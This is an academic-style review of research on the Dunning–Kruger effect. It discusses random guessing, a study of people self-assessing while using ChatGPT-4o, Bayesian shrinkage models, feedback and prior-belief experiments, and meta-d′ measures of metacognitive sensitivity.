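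In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) studied 11,229 people who took a low-stakes science literacy test and then rated how they had done. They also simulated 11,229 people who answered at random. They concluded that at least 90% of the real participants had made a sincere effort and were about as likely to underestimate their scores as to overestimate them. Random guessers could account for nearly all of the people who grossly overestimated their scores. In their analysis, guessing makes the Dunning–Kruger pattern look larger than it is.

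Participants in the 2021 studies had little financial reason to try hard. Those who took the logic test spent 23 minutes on average, compared with 37 in the pilot, and their estimates were much more weakly related to their scores than in the pilot, where the models explained about a third of the variance. The two studies used different questions and minimum times, so these differences are only weak evidence of lower effort. Including the people who failed the checks hardly changed the results, which suggests that obvious inattention did not cause the bend. However, someone who guessed slowly would still have passed the checks. Such a person has poor evidence about her answers, but for a different reason from the one Kruger and Dunning proposed.

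### The pattern with help from ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, used the 2021 logic data as a baseline for people with AI help. They gave the same 20 questions to 246 people, who had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per question. These people scored 12.98 on average, slightly below ChatGPT-4o's own average of 13.65, but thought they had scored 16.50.

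Fernandes and colleagues fitted a version of Haines's noise-plus-bias model, with one bias value and one noise value for each group. In the 2021 data, bias was 0.23 and noise 1.78. At those values, someone with the skill to score 4 out of 20 expects about 7, and someone with the skill to score 16 expects about 14.5. In the group with AI help, bias was 0.45 and noise 1.01, almost exactly the value at which noise no longer flattens the line relating expected score to skill. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect had disappeared.

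Yet the bottom quartile of that group still overestimated more than the top quartile. The bottom quartile scored 10.8 on average and estimated 15.3, while the top quartile scored 16 and estimated 17.7. Bias alone can produce such a difference, because people near the top of the scale have less room to overestimate. A bias of 0.45 with no added noise turns a 54% score into an estimate of 71%, but an 80% score into only 90%.

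The disagreement is largely about how to define the effect. Fernandes and colleagues count it as present if bias is above 0 and noise is above 1, even if noise is the same for everyone. Jansen and colleagues treat equal noise combined with optimism as the rival explanation, and require that low scorers respond less to evidence than high scorers do. The constant-error model would therefore count as a Dunning–Kruger effect under the first definition. Because Fernandes and colleagues estimated only one noise value per group, their analysis could not show whether noise varied with skill, with or without AI.

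A second study, with 452 people who expected a bonus for accurate self-estimates, gave similar results. Noise was 1.13 with AI help and 1.53 without it, and the bottom quartile again overestimated more than the top quartile in both groups. But confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally poorly in the two groups, so the lower noise with AI does not mean people had better insight into their individual answers.

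## Experiments on feedback, prior beliefs and confidence in single answers

Low scorers in the 2021 data may have responded less to the test because they had poorer evidence about their answers or because they held stronger prior beliefs. Either would pull their average estimates toward the prior in the same way, so researchers cannot tell which is responsible from one total per person, even with thousands of people.

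Researchers can learn more by changing people's evidence or prior beliefs and seeing how their self-assessments respond. They can also ask for a confidence rating on each answer, which shows more directly whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Feedback after every question

In another experiment from 2018, Jansen and colleagues improved the evidence. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk to answer 20 logic questions and told half of them after each question whether they had been right. They analysed 93 people, with these results:

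| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10.24 | 9.57 |
| Mean estimate afterwards | 8.80 | 8.27 |
| Correlation of estimate with score | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of estimate with expectation beforehand | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Fitted error rate, ε | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fitted prior mean, μ | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Without feedback, people's estimates were more closely related to what they had expected than to their actual scores. Feedback reversed this, as the weighted average predicts when the evidence has almost no noise. The reported means, standard deviations and correlations imply that someone who scored 4 would estimate about 5.9 without feedback and 3.4 with it, while someone who scored 16 would estimate about 11.5 without feedback and 13.9 with it.

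The drop in ε is less impressive than it looks, because people who learn every result can count their correct answers. Oddly, the model predicts a person's estimate from the ability she infers, even if she knows all her results. Shrinking the estimate toward her prior makes sense if she is forecasting her next test, but someone who knows she got six questions right should answer "six". People with feedback still guessed 1.3 points too low on average. A pessimistic prior explains this in the model, but they may have lost count.

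Both groups underestimated their scores, so the classic pattern did not appear. Jansen and colleagues suggest that this was because the test was harder than Kruger and Dunning's. But Moore and Healy's students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes, so difficulty alone is a doubtful explanation, and low expectations may also have mattered. The experiment shows that noisy evidence flattens the line relating estimates to scores, but not that low scorers' evidence is noisier than other people's.

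### Raising and lowering expectations

In *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, Van Marcke and colleagues (2024) changed the prior instead. In their first experiment, 50 students did three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a display contained more red or blue dots. While training for each task, they saw fake scores that supposedly compared them with earlier participants. Each student's scores were good on one task, average on another and bad on the third. After training, the students made 216 judgments per task without feedback and rated their confidence in each from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly correct).

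The 48 students in the analysis gave an average rating of 4.79 after good scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after bad ones, but they were equally accurate in all three cases. The gap between ratings after good and bad scores shrank only from 0.45 points in the first third of the test to 0.30 in the last.

A second experiment, also with 50 students, used real feedback but varied the difficulty of the training. The 47 students analysed averaged 4.88 after easy training, 4.86 after average training and 4.64 after hard training. Test accuracy again stayed the same.

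Some students may have adjusted their ratings to match the scores they had seen without feeling any more or less sure. In the first experiment, 18 of 49 said afterwards that the scores had influenced their confidence, but the effect was no larger among those 18. Van Marcke and colleagues also found that a model in which training changed students' beliefs about their ability fitted slightly better than one in which it only changed how they used the rating scale.

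This is good causal evidence that expectations affect confidence even when skill stays the same. But the experiments changed how well people expected to do, which corresponds to μ, but not how firmly they held that expectation, so they don't show whether firmer priors among low scorers caused the bend in the 2021 data.

### Learning from good and bad news

The Bayesian models take the prior as given, but people's beliefs about their ability come from earlier successes and failures. If they give good news more weight than bad, their priors will be too high. Suppose someone moves her expected success rate toward each result, and moves it twice as far after a success as after a failure. Her expectation will settle around 33% if she succeeds 20% of the time and around 89% if she succeeds 80% of the time, so the overestimate is larger for the weaker performer.

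Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, found some evidence of unequal weighting in 51 people who tapped cartoon moles on a touchscreen. During some stretches, people received good feedback only if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, while during others the feedback was random. After each hit, they judged whether the feedback reflected skill or chance. They tended to credit skill after good feedback and blame chance after bad feedback.

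A model fitted to their choices suggested two causes. People behaved as if the zone that earned good feedback were almost twice its actual size, and good feedback influenced their judgments more than bad feedback did. The inflated zone mattered more, since the model's fit worsened most when Okamoto and colleagues removed it.

People can overrate their aim and still update rationally in the narrow sense used here. Someone who wrongly believes she hit the centre reasons correctly when she blames chance for bad feedback. Giving bad feedback less weight than good is harder to reconcile with unbiased updating, which weights good and bad news equally when they are equally informative. However, Okamoto and colleagues suggest that bad feedback was more ambiguous in their task, so giving it less weight may have been partly reasonable.

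Other experiments found the opposite bias. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, 64 people changed their expectations more after results that were worse than expected (median learning rate 0.24) than after better ones (0.11). Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues (2019), in *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities*, also found that people gave more weight to bad news when they saw a chance to improve as they learned. They contrast this with classic studies in which people saw little such chance and learned more from good news. Biased learning might therefore explain optimistic priors in some settings, but it is unlikely to explain them in general.

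### Following confidence through a test

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2020), in *A rational model of sequential self-assessment*, tried to estimate the prior and the quality of the evidence separately for each person. They gave 179 people 20 algebra problems. Participants rated their confidence that they would solve each problem before attempting it, and gave one more rating at the end, for a total of 21 each.

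A person's first rating comes before any evidence from the test, so it mostly reflects her prior. The amount her ratings then rise after right answers and fall after wrong ones helps identify ε. The model also has a parameter for how strongly people respond to their most recent answers. When this parameter is zero, people treat the whole test as evidence about one fixed ability.

The fitted values varied widely between people. One person's prior mean matched the ability to solve about 73% of average problems, with an ε of 0.25, while another's matched about 15%, with an ε of 0.05. The constant-error model uses a single pair of values for everyone, so it misses these differences.

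The evidence for the extra parameter was mixed. A likelihood-ratio test favoured including it, but the BIC was lower without it, and adding it significantly improved the fit for only 35 people. The model also fixes the firmness of everyone's prior, so someone with an unusually firm prior can still be mistaken for someone with poor evidence. More importantly, Jansen and colleagues did not report whether people who solved fewer problems had higher error rates, which would test the score-dependent model more directly.

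### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Researchers can measure insight more precisely by collecting a confidence rating after each answer. They begin with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart. In a puzzle with two options, someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Someone who has no preference for either option has a d′ of about 1 if she gets 69% right and about 2 if she gets 84% right.

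Metacognitive sensitivity, or meta-d′, measures how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. It is the d′ that someone with perfect insight into her own evidence would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Because meta-d′ and d′ use the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get metacognitive efficiency. A person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6 has an efficiency of 0.8, as does someone with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. The weaker performer's confidence is less informative, but she makes equally good use of the information she has.

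Metacognitive bias is a person's tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Researchers measure it by taking the person's average confidence in right answers and average confidence in wrong answers, then averaging those two numbers equally. Suppose two people both rate their right answers 4 and their wrong answers 2. If one gets 90% right and the other 50%, their overall average ratings are 3.8 and 3, but both have a bias of 3.

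McIntosh and colleagues used these measures in a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. They tested 151 students and graduates, mostly from Edinburgh, on puzzles that asked which of two shapes completed a pattern. Everyone attempted 48 baseline puzzles, then 90 test puzzles, rating their confidence in each test answer from 1 to 4. At the end, they estimated their rank and their score on the test puzzles.

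The baseline puzzles measured skill separately, so the team did not have to use the same score to sort people and to calculate their errors. The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared, with baseline skill correlating at −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and at −0.43 with errors in estimated score. Using the same score twice therefore cannot explain the pattern, though people's estimates could still be shrinking toward a shared expectation.

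People with a lower d′ also had lower metacognitive sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.66. But metacognitive efficiency was essentially unrelated to d′, with a correlation of −0.13 (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.05). Weak performers had less information about which answers were right but used it about as well as strong performers did.

The sensitivity result agrees with the score-dependent model, in which low scorers more often misjudge their answers. The efficiency result suggests that they may not have a separate deficit in self-judgment. Someone who cannot see the rule behind a puzzle has little information for either choosing an answer or judging it. This explanation fits the part of the dual-burden account in which people use the same knowledge for both tasks. The efficiency result counts against a stronger version, in which unskilled people are also worse at using the information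 they have.

### Unsure or overconfident

A person's overall confidence can be high or low even when it hardly differs between right and wrong answers. In the puzzle study, people with a lower d′ were less confident overall, with a correlation of 0.30 between d′ and metacognitive bias. The weakest performers' confidence ratings averaged about 2.3, roughly the same as the strongest performers' ratings for their wrong answers.

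McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the weakest performers were appropriately unsure. That is plausible, but a person who is almost guessing should arguably choose 1, the lowest rating, which means "very uncertain". McIntosh and colleagues reply that people may read that rating as confidence that an answer is wrong. Researchers could settle this by asking people for the percentage chance that they are right, but not by using ratings in words.

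In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 537 UK adults. Participants judged 30 statements about viruses, vaccines and probability as true or false and rated their confidence in each judgment. The correlation between knowledge and metacognitive bias was 0.26. People with less knowledge gave similarly low confidence ratings to their right and wrong answers. This suggests low metacognitive sensitivity, although the test was unsuitable for calculating meta-d′.

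People who were more sceptical knew less on average and were slightly less confident. But only 21 participants scored on the sceptical side of the scale, so the study provides little evidence about committed sceptics. The more sceptical participants could also still have been overconfident, despite being less confident than others. At the lowest score, 28%, the fitted line gives an average confidence of 2.0, or "a little confident", although tossing a coin would have got about half the answers right.

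McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 2,043 hospital visitors, who rated their knowledge of Covid at close to 7 out of 10 whether they did well or badly on a quiz. But those who did worst were considerably less certain of their individual answers. People can evidently overrate their overall knowledge while doubting many of the answers that should inform that rating.

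Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, report a different result for 383 undergraduates who took a 20-item English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which Coutinho and colleagues take as support for the dual-burden account. Their conference abstract includes neither averages nor the high performers' confidence levels, so it is weaker evidence than the Registered Report.

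The results may be more compatible than they seem. A Bayesian model predicts that if a person has poor evidence about her answers, her confidence in each one will stay close to her prior. Suppose that 45% of the time, her evidence about whether an answer is right is misleading. If she expects to get 70% right, she should on average be about 70% confident in her right answers and 69% confident in her wrong ones. If she expects to get 40% right, the figures are about 41% and 40%. In both cases she is nearly as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones, and whether she seems overconfident or unsure depends on how well she expected to do.

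Language students may have expected to do better than people facing abstract puzzles, or they may have followed wrong rules that felt right. McIntosh and colleagues accept that such rules can lead to confident errors, but they regard these as special cases.

### Whether poor evidence causes the overestimation

The dual-burden account requires that low performers have poor insight and that this poor insight causes their overestimation. McIntosh and colleagues tested this with a path analysis, which divides the relation between baseline skill and estimation error into routes through other variables. For rank, the total relation was −0.54, the sum of −0.68 through test performance and +0.14 through metacognitive sensitivity and bias. For scores, the total was −0.30, the sum of −0.45 through performance and +0.15 through sensitivity. Differences in insight therefore slightly weakened the pattern,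 and McIntosh and colleagues concluded that this refutes the dual-burden account.

The result for scores is less decisive. Estimation error is the estimate minus the test score, so performance affects it partly by arithmetic. The analysis also assumes that sensitivity affects error in the same direction across the whole sample. In the shrinkage model, the average error is (1 − w)(m − s), so poorer evidence makes people who score below their expectation overestimate more and people who score above it underestimate more. On a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 a perfect score, participants averaged 77.5 but estimated only 62.4. In a sample that mostly underestimated itself, shrinkage would make people with poorer evidence underestimate more on average. The indirect effect through sensitivity would then oppose the Dunning–Kruger pattern, as it did.

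McIntosh and colleagues also compared their models on the Akaike information criterion, which works much like the BIC. A version with only the performance route scored 2,885 points lower for rank. But that version omits two measured variables, so it is fitted to less data, and the comparison gives almost no evidence about whether insight matters.

The rank result is harder for the dual-burden account to explain. People placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, so poor evidence combined with an optimistic prior should have added to overestimation. The indirect effect through sensitivity should therefore have strengthened the pattern, but this effect weakened it.
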